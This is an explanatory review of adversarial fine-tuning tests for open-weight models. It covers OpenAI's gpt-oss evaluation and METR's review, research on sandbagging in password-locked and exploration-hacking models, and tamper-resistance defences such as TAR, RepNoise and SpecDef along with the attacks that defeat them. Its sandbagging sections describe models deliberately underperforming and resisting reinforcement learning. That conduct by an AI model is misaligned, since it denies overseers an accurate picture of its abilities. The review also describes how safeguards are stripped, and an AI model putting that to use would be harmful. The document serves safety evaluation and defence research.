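If *p* is 10% and attempts are independent, the chance of success passes 75% after 14 attempts. With the same *p* and an α of 0.5, it takes about 174. For gpt-oss, the researchers estimated that it would take 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. They call this estimate naive, and it depends on the curve keeping the same shape well beyond a dozen attempts.

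Whether 367 attempts would deter an attacker depends on the target. A well-funded group searching open-source code for vulnerabilities can fail as often as it likes on its own machines, but someone attacking a live system would risk discovery with each failure.

### Why refusals mattered less in cybersecurity

The two factors that caused most of the improvement in biology had almost no effect in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss refused none of the cybersecurity tasks, so anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove. The ordinary version of o3 refused only 0.7% of them, so the researchers used it for comparison instead of a helpful-only version.

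Browsing didn't help much either. After training, the model didn't try to search the web in 74% of its attempts, and browsing found information that helped it make progress only 4% of the time. A security challenge requires the model to work on a particular system, so its solution is less likely to be written down somewhere than the answer to a biology question.

The model failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints and gave up too early on promising approaches, rather than because it lacked security knowledge. Sometimes it guessed the answer instead of continuing. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to carry out long tasks with tools, and further training on a few hundred security exercises did not correct these faults.

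Refusals may still provide some protection against cyberattacks despite these results. Capture-the-flag challenges are a normal part of a security education, so a model has little reason to refuse them. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to decline illicit requests, and the model might well refuse someone who openly asked for help attacking a company. Anti-refusal training would then help the attacker, but the test scores would not reflect that benefit.

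### The decision to release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviewed the testing. It concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability in biology or cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's own training system. Under the company's framework, the group makes recommendations, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

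Wallace and colleagues did not try to determine the risk level, which they describe as a broader judgement that also considers how an attack might happen and what safeguards are available. In their original abstract, they write that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they conclude instead that the "net new harm" from the release is limited.

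The case that the model was below High capability depended on a comparison with o3. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had judged o3 to be below that threshold in all three areas, so a model generally weaker than o3 should be below it too. In cybersecurity, OpenAI considered even its best released models well short of High capability.

The margin in biology was much narrower. On 17 July 2025, less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI published its system card for ChatGPT agent, a model it treated as having High capability in biology. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3, which was just below OpenAI's High threshold, and not with ChatGPT agent. Their results show roughly how the modified model compared with o3, but not how much more it would have had to improve to reach the threshold.

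OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It gave this marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases because it could not effectively intervene afterwards. It concluded that the release would not be a significant advance, but the evidence for that changed during testing. At first, the main model for comparison was DeepSeek R1-0528, which the modified gpt-oss generally outperformed in SecureBio's assessment. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with the modified model. If OpenAI had finished testing before those models appeared, the same gpt-oss scores would have looked more like an advance.

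METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, was one of three outside reviewers who examined the method before the release. OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they marked as urgent. It added training data on protocols, created TroubleshootingBench and reported failures due to refusals separately from those due to a lack of ability.

### What the researchers may have missed

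Eric Wallace described the aim as estimating a rough "upper bound" on the harm attackers could do, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The study lists several limitations that mean the real limit could be higher.

The training data was fairly small and had gaps. The cybersecurity set, for example, covered cryptography well but contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The researchers also gave the model only simple tools. Other studies had got better results from systems that track progress and divide the work among several agents, or that provide specialised security software. More pretraining might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning couldn't bring out, including material that OpenAI had filtered from the original training data.

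OpenAI makes a similar admission in the model card, where it says that its results on the security challenges are probably lower bounds and that better tools or methods could raise the scores substantially. The study is therefore better evidence of what one strong team could achieve than of the most anyone could achieve.

Some scores, especially in cybersecurity, have margins of error several percentage points wide, so a gap of one point between gpt-oss and o3 means very little. The ranking of the models also changes from one test to another. Most of the tests substitute harmless tasks for the steps an attacker would find difficult, so a high score does not prove that a model could help someone complete an attack.

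Wallace and colleagues mention practical differences that test scores leave out, such as how easily people can fine-tune and run a model, or how often it makes things up. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single processor, which helps an attacker. But without web access, it gave wrong answers to 78.2% of the questions in one test of factual knowledge, and a novice might not notice such errors.

### A comparison from 2025

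OpenAI's method has stayed useful longer than its results. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for developers to treat worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open-weight release.

The findings about gpt-oss are relative to the models of mid-2025. Developers have since released stronger open-weight models, including successors to Kimi K2, so gpt-oss is no longer among the strongest. That makes its continued availability less important, but OpenAI's reassuring result doesn't carry over to newer releases, each of which would need its own test.

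The threshold was closest in biology. If open-weight models also trail the best closed models there by the estimated six to twelve months, they would have matched ChatGPT agent between January and July 2026. This is only a rough projection, but Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models could reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

Closed models have advanced much further in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had reached the Critical level, two levels above where OpenAI had placed all its models a year earlier. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Weaknesses in general ability, such as poor use of time and giving up too soon, held gpt-oss back. Developers try to correct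 these weaknesses in every new model, so an attacker who starts from a better model may no longer need to fix them.

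## How well the test stands in for a real attacker

The reasoning behind a test like OpenAI's is that a developer has better training methods, more data and more computing power than almost any attacker. If the developer tries to bring out a dangerous ability and fails, an attacker should fail too.

### The argument and its premises

Having better tools isn't the same as getting the most out of them. Call the methods a developer could use D, the ones it actually tries before release T, and the ones attackers will use over the life of the model A. Let best(X) stand for the highest level of dangerous ability that any method in a set X brings out. The test gives a safe estimate only if

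best(A) ≤ best(T)

The developer's superior tools support a different claim, that best(A) ≤ best(D). Since T is only part of D, best(T) can't exceed best(D) either. The attackers' result, best(A), and the test result, best(T), therefore have the same upper limit, and which is higher depends on how much of its advantage the developer used in the test. A company that tests a model for two weeks with excellent tools could get less out of it than someone with ordinary tools and a year to work.

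Even the claim about tools doesn't hold for every release. It is plausible when OpenAI is the developer and the attacker works alone, but less plausible when a government or a larger company might modify a small developer's model.

The argument also depends on the developer's lead lasting as long as people use the model, which could be indefinitely once the weights are published. Test scores must also track the harm that people could do, and training must bring out the model's full ability, because others may find an ability that the developer missed.

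### Where the test may overstate the danger

An attacker without OpenAI's training system and internal data should end up with a weaker model. In biology the difference may be small, because Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding a web browser, neither of which requires secret methods.

Cost protects the largest models to some extent. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI say they think the risk from such models lies mainly with well-resourced actors, but they point out that one modified copy can reach many users. The attacker who matters most is therefore the most capable one willing to share a modified model, so the limited means of other attackers offer less protection than they seem to.

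Inferring real harm from test scores is probably a larger source of overstatement. A model can explain a laboratory step correctly to someone who then can't carry it out, and written tests don't measure whether an attacker could get materials and equipment without being noticed. The tests could also understate the harm if a model helps most with a step they leave out.

### Where the test may understate the danger

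The gpt-oss team used small datasets and simple tools, and did not continue the model's pretraining. More fine-tuning of the same kind would not have made up for all of these limits. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that fine-tuning a model to bring out an ability doesn't show what the model could gain from tools, agent software, or training runs large enough to teach it new skills.

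An attacker can also return to a published model's weights years later with better methods than the developer had when testing the model. Casper and colleagues cite work in which a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning raised a model's performance well above its advertised level. They call such untapped ability a capability overhang, and say that researchers don't understand it well in open-weight models.

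After an open model is released, attackers can also get help from newer models, which no test before release can include. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning an open model on harmless outputs from a stronger closed model can raise its harmful ability, closing about 40% of the gap between the two. The gain grows with the strength of the closed model.

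A developer can allow for this by leaving a safety margin. Concordia AI and Z.AI argue that open-weight models should trigger concern at lower levels of ability than closed ones, because the developer can't add safeguards later to reduce some of the risk. For gpt-oss, the margin in biology was narrow.

### METR's review

Outside reviewers can help judge whether a developer has tried hard enough. METR reviewed the method for the gpt-oss tests before OpenAI ran the final experiments, and published an account of its review in October 2025. OpenAI supplied an early draft of its paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, a closed model on which it had first tried the method. METR and the other reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions.

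OpenAI asked METR only for recommendations on better elicitation or additional tests. The recommendations had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and take no more than 14 business days to implement with data OpenAI could obtain. The time limit probably ruled out slower work, such as a trial with human participants. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or the merits of releasing its weights.

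OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the one it had imagined. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights, which could give a novice the benefit of expert training.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent. According to METR, OpenAI implemented eight, including five of the urgent ones, though OpenAI puts the total at nine.

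| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented | Urgent | Urgent and implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The review therefore did more to improve how hard OpenAI pushed the model than to widen the range of tests.

Two of the urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the test of finding errors in published laboratory protocols. METR considered it especially important because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests OpenAI used at the time. The decision about whether a model had High capability could therefore depend heavily on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added training data that resembled the test more closely.

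In response to the other urgent requests about elicitation, OpenAI described its imagined attacker more clearly and published results for a version of gpt-oss with only its refusals removed. It also showed how performance changed with more computing power per question. METR counts this last request as implemented, although it says OpenAI provided the results for only one test.

The request for clear criteria for High capability, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed, remained partly unresolved. OpenAI replied that it decides whether a model has High capability through a holistic process, not from test results alone. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

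METR concluded that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent recommendations, but METR still had concerns about the thresholds. Ideally, METR says, a developer would publish its thresholds and not change them for each new model. If new tests make that impractical, the developer could share updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before using them. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell how much higher a model would have had to score for the developer to judge it too dangerous.

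METR did this work under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. OpenAI treats drafts as confidential, so it asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper, and METR did. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions. The review is good evidence that OpenAI improved its method after outside criticism, but it doesn't show that the improved method found everything an attacker could.

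### What removing refusals can show

The argument from superior tools matters little for a helpful-only version, because almost anyone with the weights can recover the ability that refusals hid. It matters much more for domain training, where the result depends on good data and effort. The helpful-only score is therefore roughly the minimum a competent attacker will get, while the score after domain training estimates what a well-equipped attacker might reach.

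Neither version is certain to expose sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. A model might do this to avoid revealing a dangerous ability, or because a developer had trained it to look weak. Poor training could also make a model underperform by accident, for instance if an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge only hid it.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether experts could detect models that perform below their real ability. The researchers came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. The password let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. A second team, which didn't have the password, had to identify the two models. Using prompts, transcripts and the models' activations,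 it classified only one of the five correctly. Once the rules allowed it to train the models, it classified two correctly.

Anti-refusal training cut refusals to almost zero, but neither of the locked models did any better on the tests, and most scores got worse. A developer relying on a helpful-only version would have underestimated both models. Earlier studies had more success with anti-refusal training, though Taylor and colleagues note that these often used training requests much closer to the tests.

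They also suggest that training a model only to avoid explicit refusals could teach it to underperform instead, similar to the empty compliance that a badly designed reward encourages. A refusal rate of nearly 0% therefore doesn't show that a model is performing as well as it can.

### How reliably training reveals hidden ability

Correct worked examples were much more effective in the same experiment. Training a locked model on a single correct solution restored its full performance on that kind of task. But the solution had to come from the kind of task the model was underperforming on. One model underperformed only on security challenges, and training it on solutions to other problems barely changed its security score.

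Greenblatt and colleagues had reported similar results for models with about 7 billion parameters. They trained each model to perform well when it received a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on one good example was often enough to restore most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often restored ability in others, even when each subject had its own password. But poor examples left some of the ability hidden, no matter how many the researchers used.

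Dangerous abilities are hard to test because a developer may not have good examples to train on. It can easily provide correct answers to exam questions, but not good demonstrations of an open-ended task that few people know how to do. Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples, but Greenblatt and colleagues found it less reliable than training on them. It restored most of the ability in coding, where the locked models still got some answers right, but worked poorly in maths, where they produced too few correct solutions to reward. Compliance training has the same problem when a model refuses every time.

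A model can also learn to resist reinforcement learning. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models with 14 billion parameters to underperform on selected tasks, then tried to recover the lost ability. In one experiment, based on OpenAI's biology test of gpt-oss, reinforcement learning failed to recover the ability and accuracy fell, although the same model kept improving when nothing in the prompt indicated a test. In other experiments, models that had learned less thoroughly to underperform did recover. Supervised training on correct examples quickly restored the ability even in the resistant models.

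These results show a weakness in the argument from superior tools, because OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning to increase gpt-oss's abilities. If the model had been underperforming this consistently, OpenAI could have missed an ability that an attacker with less computing power but better examples would later find.

The published results show no sign that gpt-oss held back during training. It refused dangerous requests openly, and OpenAI's brief attempt at supervised training in cybersecurity produced very little gain. Jang and colleagues also had to train their models to hold back. They found that leading models could reason about holding back if they had enough information about their situation, but were less likely to do it. A separate model that monitored the outputs could usually distinguish models that were holding back from ones that were less capable.

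*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared fine-tuning with several methods that leave the weights unchanged. It tested them on models with hidden abilities and recommended fine-tuning. Prompting worked in some cases, but steering, which alters a model's activations while it runs, did not. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning succeeded.

In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) got much better results from steering. Earlier versions pushed the model's activations in a chosen direction. Le and colleagues instead set the activations' value along that direction to what it is when the model performs honestly. In eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did.

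This helps explain why the earlier attempts failed. Accuracy stayed low until the activations passed a threshold, then rose sharply, so a push that was slightly too weak had almost no effect. The method requires a few paired examples of the model performing honestly and underperforming, which a developer may not have if it doesn't know what triggers the behaviour. Le and colleagues still consider fine-tuning the most reliable of the methods that change a model's weights.

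Even so, fine-tuning can recover less than a good prompt does. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared methods on versions of the open-weight model Mistral. Some had a password lock, and others had been trained with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations when it deals with a chosen subject. The table gives each method's accuracy.

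| Method | Password lock, base model | Password lock, instruction-trained | Circuit breaking, base model | Circuit breaking, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Low-rank adaptation | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| The paper's own edit | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

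On the password-locked models, worked examples in the prompt did better than both kinds of fine-tuning, but on the circuit-broken base model they did much worse than fine-tuning. The fine-tuning results also varied widely when the researchers repeated the same experiment. A developer usually won't know in advance how an ability is hidden, so running one method once could miss much of what a model can do.

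Fine-tuning did better in a larger comparison by Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They started from the principle that engineers should test a critical system under at least as much stress as they expect it to face. Tests that use only prompts can't guarantee this, because nobody can try every prompt. The worst behaviour these tests find is only a lower bound on the worst possible.

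Che and colleagues used eight methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama 3 8B, producing 65 models, and then tried to restore the knowledge. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the models. Fine-tuning also matched or beat a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which had kept it secret from most of the team, on 60 models. In models that were still generally useful after the suppression, fine-tuning restored more than 30 percentage points of accuracy within 16 updates.

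All 65 models were made from the same 8-billion-parameter model, so other models may behave differently. The results don't directly contradict the Mistral experiment, because the two studies used different prompts and hid the abilities in different ways. Fine-tuning is probably the best single method for finding hidden ability, especially with good examples, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one.

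### What a convincing test would report

Developers have no standard procedure for these tests. When Casper and colleagues wrote their survey, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They warn that without common tests, developers may miss harmful abilities and may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well on whichever test they choose.

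A convincing report would state how much money, time, expertise and data the imagined attacker has, and how much of each the developer used. Readers could then check whether the developer tried at least as hard as the attacker would. The report would also list the methods that failed and how thoroughly the developer tried each one.

A developer can't try every attack, but a small, varied selection may be enough. Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in how well eleven attacks worked on their models. Similar attacks tended to succeed on the same models, so a developer would learn more from adding a different type of attack than from adding another of the same type. To test for hidden abilities, the selection should include supervised training on correct examples of the task, where they exist.

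The report should plot ability against effort as well as give a final score, because a single score doesn't show whether more effort would have helped. Suppose a modified model scores 40% after the developer spends 10,000 dollars, 45% after 100,000 and 50% after a million. The score rises by five points with every tenfold increase in spending, so an attacker with ten million dollars might reach 55%. If the scores were 40%, 49% and 50% instead, spending more on the same method would probably achieve little. A different method could still do better, so the plot should cover more than one method.

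The unit used to measure an attacker's effort affects how reassuring such a curve looks. Casper and colleagues note that researchers use training steps, tokens, computing power and other measures, which makes studies hard to compare. A thousand training steps may sound like a serious obstacle but cost very little on a small model. Effort measured in money and skilled labour would be easier to relate to a real attacker.

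A developer should run the same test on rival models, because if it trains only its own, it can't tell how much its release would add to what attackers already have. Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to do this for every model they compared. Testing frameworks such as the one Hossain and colleagues built make this easier by applying the same attacks to different models. Domain training is more expensive, but a developer could at least repeat it on the strongest rival, with the same data, tools and budget.

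## Training that is meant to resist later fine-tuning

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer that finds the model easy to turn into a helpful-only version can try to make it resist fine-tuning. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this in the past few years. Most are meant to make safeguards harder to remove, since nobody can stop a person who has the weights from training the model further. In outside tests, most of these defences have made removal only a little harder, and the stronger ones have usually made the model less useful.

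### What counts as resistance

A defence must do more than resist attack, since a randomly scrambled model would resist very well but would be useless. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions. First, the defence should maximise the number of training steps an attacker needs to raise the model's harmfulness score to a threshold chosen by the developer. Second, the defended model should stay about as useful as the original. Third, it should resist training on harmful examples that the developer did not use to build the defence. Fourth, it should learn harmless tasks about as quickly as the original, because many people download open weights to adapt them.

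Plotting harmful ability against the attacker's total spending is more informative than counting training steps, as it is in a developer's own tests before release. For an ordinary model, the curve rises almost at once. A defence might delay the rise or lower the level at which the curve flattens out. A test with a small fixed budget can't distinguish between these effects, because it may end before a delayed rise begins.

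The delay also has to be long. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they are unsure whether finding training data would slow an attacker down. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) exclude attackers who could spend a large share of what the model cost to pretrain, since they could train their own model without safeguards. For gpt-oss-120b, renting the processors for training would cost about ten million dollars. A defence could be useful if it raised the attacker's cost to anywhere between those two figures.

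*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defences into two strategies. Anchoring is meant to stop harmful fine-tuning from making progress. Self-destruction lets it make progress but ruins the model's other abilities, so the attacker gets a model that complies with harmful requests but is too damaged to be useful.

### Training against a simulated attacker

The best-known anchoring defence is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa's team introduced in August 2024. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and then trains it in two nested loops. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 64 steps. In the outer loop, the developer measures how unsafe the attacked copy is and adjusts the original model so that a copy attacked in the same way would be safer.

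The adjustment lowers a loss, which is a number that measures how badly a model does at something. TAR looks for the weights that minimise

λ₁ × average safety loss after a simulated attack + λ₂ × usefulness loss before any attack

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resistance and usefulness. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of a 64-step attack would be very expensive. TAR therefore uses an approximation that treats the attack as a fixed change added to the original weights.

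The choice of safety loss was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to make the attacker's loss as high as possible, it learned to make the loss spike during the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They got better results for dangerous knowledge by making the attacked model as uncertain as possible about each next token, which eventually blocked the simulated attacker at every step. For refusals, they trained the attacked model to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer.

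TAR was tested on Llama 3 8B with multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, where guessing scores 25%. On biosecurity, the undefended model scored 70.5%. The TAR version scored 28.1% before any attack and an average of 35.2% after 26 fine-tuning attacks, while models with other defences returned to between 61% and 66%. TAR also kept scores close to chance in chemistry and cybersecurity. However, accuracy on unrelated subjects fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

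Even in the original paper, TAR did much less to protect refusals, the behaviour that helpful-only training removes. Across five fine-tuning attacks, the attack success rate averaged about 64% for the TAR version and 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Scrambling harmful representations

Representation noising, or RepNoise, doesn't simulate an attacker. It targets the information behind harmful answers, which ordinary safety training leaves in place. As *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, RepNoise shifts the goal from keeping outputs safe to removing that information. It minimises

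loss on harmless text + α × distance from noise − β × loss on harmful text

The first term preserves the model's ordinary abilities. The last has a minus sign, so training makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. Rosati and colleagues found that these two terms alone were not enough, because the activations could still hold the information an attacker needed. The middle term pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise in every layer. Truly random activations would contain no information about the text, so an attacker would have to teach the model that material again.

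In the first tests, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on up to 10,000 harmful examples and had a classifier rate the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on the attack, but the RepNoise version never scored above 0.13. Additional ordinary safety training did not protect the model.

As a control, they also fine-tuned an untrained model with random weights. The classifier rated it between 0.82 and 0.86 after the larger attacks, because the model had learned to imitate the harmful examples. A defence that lowers the score may therefore have changed only the style of the answers.

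### Making fine-tuning slow or self-defeating

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tried to slow down training itself. At each step, a training algorithm moves the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets how far. Where the loss curves steeply, a long step overshoots and makes things worse. For the simplest algorithm, the best safe choice is

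learning rate = 1 ÷ *L*

where *L* is a limit on how steeply the loss can curve. The larger *L* is, the shorter each step must be and the more steps training takes.

Their method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), makes the loss curve far more steeply without changing the model's answers. It replaces a layer's grid of weights *W* with two grids that have the same combined effect:

*W* = *C* × *W*′

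Here *W*′ greatly amplifies some of the signals passing through it, and *C* shrinks them back. Suppose a single weight of 2 is replaced by two weights, 0.0001 and 20,000, whose product is still 2. Adding 0.0001 to the original weight would change it only to 2.0001, but adding 0.0001 to the smaller new weight doubles the product to 4. Ordinary training steps therefore ruin a model built this way, and steps small enough to avoid the damage may be lost to rounding.

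The researchers tested SpecDef on a version of Llama 3.1 8B in which another method had suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning brought accuracy above 60% within about 120 steps at every learning rate they tried. With a strong enough version of SpecDef, the model broke down every time and its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Before any attack, SpecDef changed scores on standard tests by at most about one percentage point. Applying it to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds.

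SpecDef can speed up fine-tuning if the developer stretches the signals too little. When it is strong enough to work, it blocks training on every subject, including harmless ones, so it fails the condition that people should still be able to adapt the model.

The paper also proves a limit on this approach. Let *M* be the largest factor by which any layer stretches a signal. An attacker who understands the defence can reduce *M* to *M*^(1/*k*) by making the model up to about *k* times larger. If *M* is a million and *k* is 3, the factor falls to 100. This favours the attacker, because squaring *M* only doubles the size of the model the attacker needs. In an experiment on a model with 360 million parameters, the attacker needed a model about four times larger to undo a stretch factor of 100,000, and about ten times larger for a factor of ten million. In the second case, each training step took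 only 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

Self-destructing defences link harmful and harmless abilities instead. One of them, SEAM, uses the gradient, which is the direction in which a change to the weights alters the loss fastest. As Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain, SEAM minimises

cos(gradient on harmful answers, gradient on harmless answers)

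The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. At −1, each step that improves the model's harmful answers makes its harmless ones worse. The developer combines this with refusal training and a term that makes harmful answers less likely. A related defence, CTRAP, simulates one step of harmful training and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary messages with only a fixed error token.

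### How the defences fared in outside tests

Papers that introduce a defence often report that it resists fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers did the testing, the best defences held for only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and those that lasted longest tended to damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

TAR and RepNoise were among the first of these methods to have their results challenged. In December 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues published an evaluation of both. According to Zloczower and colleagues, Qi's team repeated the attacks with small changes, such as a different random seed, prompt format or set of examples, and these changes were enough to overturn conclusions from the original papers. Some of the reported resistance depended on test details that an attacker would have no reason to copy.

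In the SpecDef paper, Rosati and colleagues attacked ten earlier defences for hazardous knowledge at five learning rates, and none held at all five. TAR kept accuracy at 31% for the full 510 steps at the lowest rate, so it would have looked successful if they had tested only that rate. At the other four rates, accuracy passed 60% after about 66 to 126 steps. RepNoise lasted no more than about 40 steps at those rates, so TAR added only a few dozen steps of delay.

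Hossain and colleagues tested whether defences protect refusals. Their benchmark included five defended versions of Llama 3 8B released by the defences' own developers, so faulty reimplementation can't explain the results. Under the same attacks and limit on lost ability as in their main comparison, only TAR noticeably lowered the worst-case StrongREJECT score, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But the TAR model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight percentage points of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

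They also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD ended within 0.04 of the undefended score on both the chat version of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. T-Vaccine and CTRL gave very little protection, with harmfulness still averaging at least 0.70 after malicious attacks, and they cut the two Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from around 40% to below 10%.

Several of these defences did better against the weaker attackers they were designed to stop. Hossain's team tested an attack limited to 64 steps, with only 2% of its training data harmful. Tuning Booster for this attack lowered Qwen3 8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Tuning TAR in the same way lowered the score of Llama 3 8B's chat version from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full attack, models with tuned defences all still scored 0.82 or higher.

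Zloczower's team strengthened attacks in the simplest way, by running them for longer. They applied six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and attacked each combination at three learning rates, checking the model 21 times during each run. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 at the end, and the undefended model scored 0.528.

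The defences differed more than the count of 72 out of 72 suggests, since the smallest increase was only 0.022. The table shows four of the runs at the highest learning rate. Ability is average accuracy on 600 questions from standard tests.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Ability at release | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 7B | 0.393 | 45.1% | 53.7% |
| CTRAP, Zephyr 7B | 0.521 | 57.4% | 50.1% |
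| VAA, Qwen3 8B | 0.241 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| VAA, Zephyr 7B | 0.069 or less | 42.5% | 37.8% |

Vaccine failed outright, because the attacker got a model that was both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is meant to make a harmful model useless, but the attacker's model lost only about seven percentage points in capability. VAA did best, because it kept Zephyr's harmfulness low throughout, and on Qwen3 the attack destroyed much of the model's ability. But even before the attack, VAA had made Zephyr much weaker than the undefended version, which scored 66.4%.

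In most runs, harmfulness rose at about the same stage as in the undefended model, so many of the defences hardly delayed the attack. The study used one set of harmful examples, ran each combination once, and did not include RepNoise or TAR. VAA might also have failed on Zephyr under a longer attack than the study ran.

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues applied SEAM and TAR to Llama 3.1 8B and then attacked the models with directional ablation. SEAM is supposed to penalize harmful training, but directional ablation involves no training. On three benchmarks, the SEAM version complied with 0% to 2% of harmful requests before the attack and 73% to 96% afterwards, not far below the 85% to 97% for an undefended model.

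TAR held up better, though the size of its advantage is uncertain. Compliance rose from 5% to 26% on one benchmark and from 4% to more than 60% on another. On the third, the paper gives 33% in one place and 77% in another. The scoring also makes the attack look stronger, because a request counted as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack succeeded. Choosing ten variants in advance still achieved about 85% of the full effect on average. Kuo's team then added a simulated ablation to the defensive training, which reduced the success of such attacks by 10% to 20%, but this approach requires developers to anticipate each type of attack separately.

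### Defences against reinforcement learning

Most of these defences assume that the attacker will use supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects harmful answers, simulates someone training the model to imitate them, and trains the model to resist this. In reinforcement learning that rewards compliance, the model learns from answers it writes itself, so the training can take a course that the developer never simulated.

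Liu and colleagues found some evidence of this problem when they tested T-Vaccine, which trains a model to keep refusing while the developer disturbs its most vulnerable layers. With their 64 harmful requests, the defence lowered the attack success rate by 14.7 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 6.7 after reinforcement learning. With a mixture of 100 harmful and 900 harmless examples, it lowered the rate by 6.0 points after supervised fine-tuning and raised it by 0.8 after reinforcement learning. They think T-Vaccine did worse against reinforcement learning because it prepares a model using fixed data, which can't account for what the model will find by exploring.

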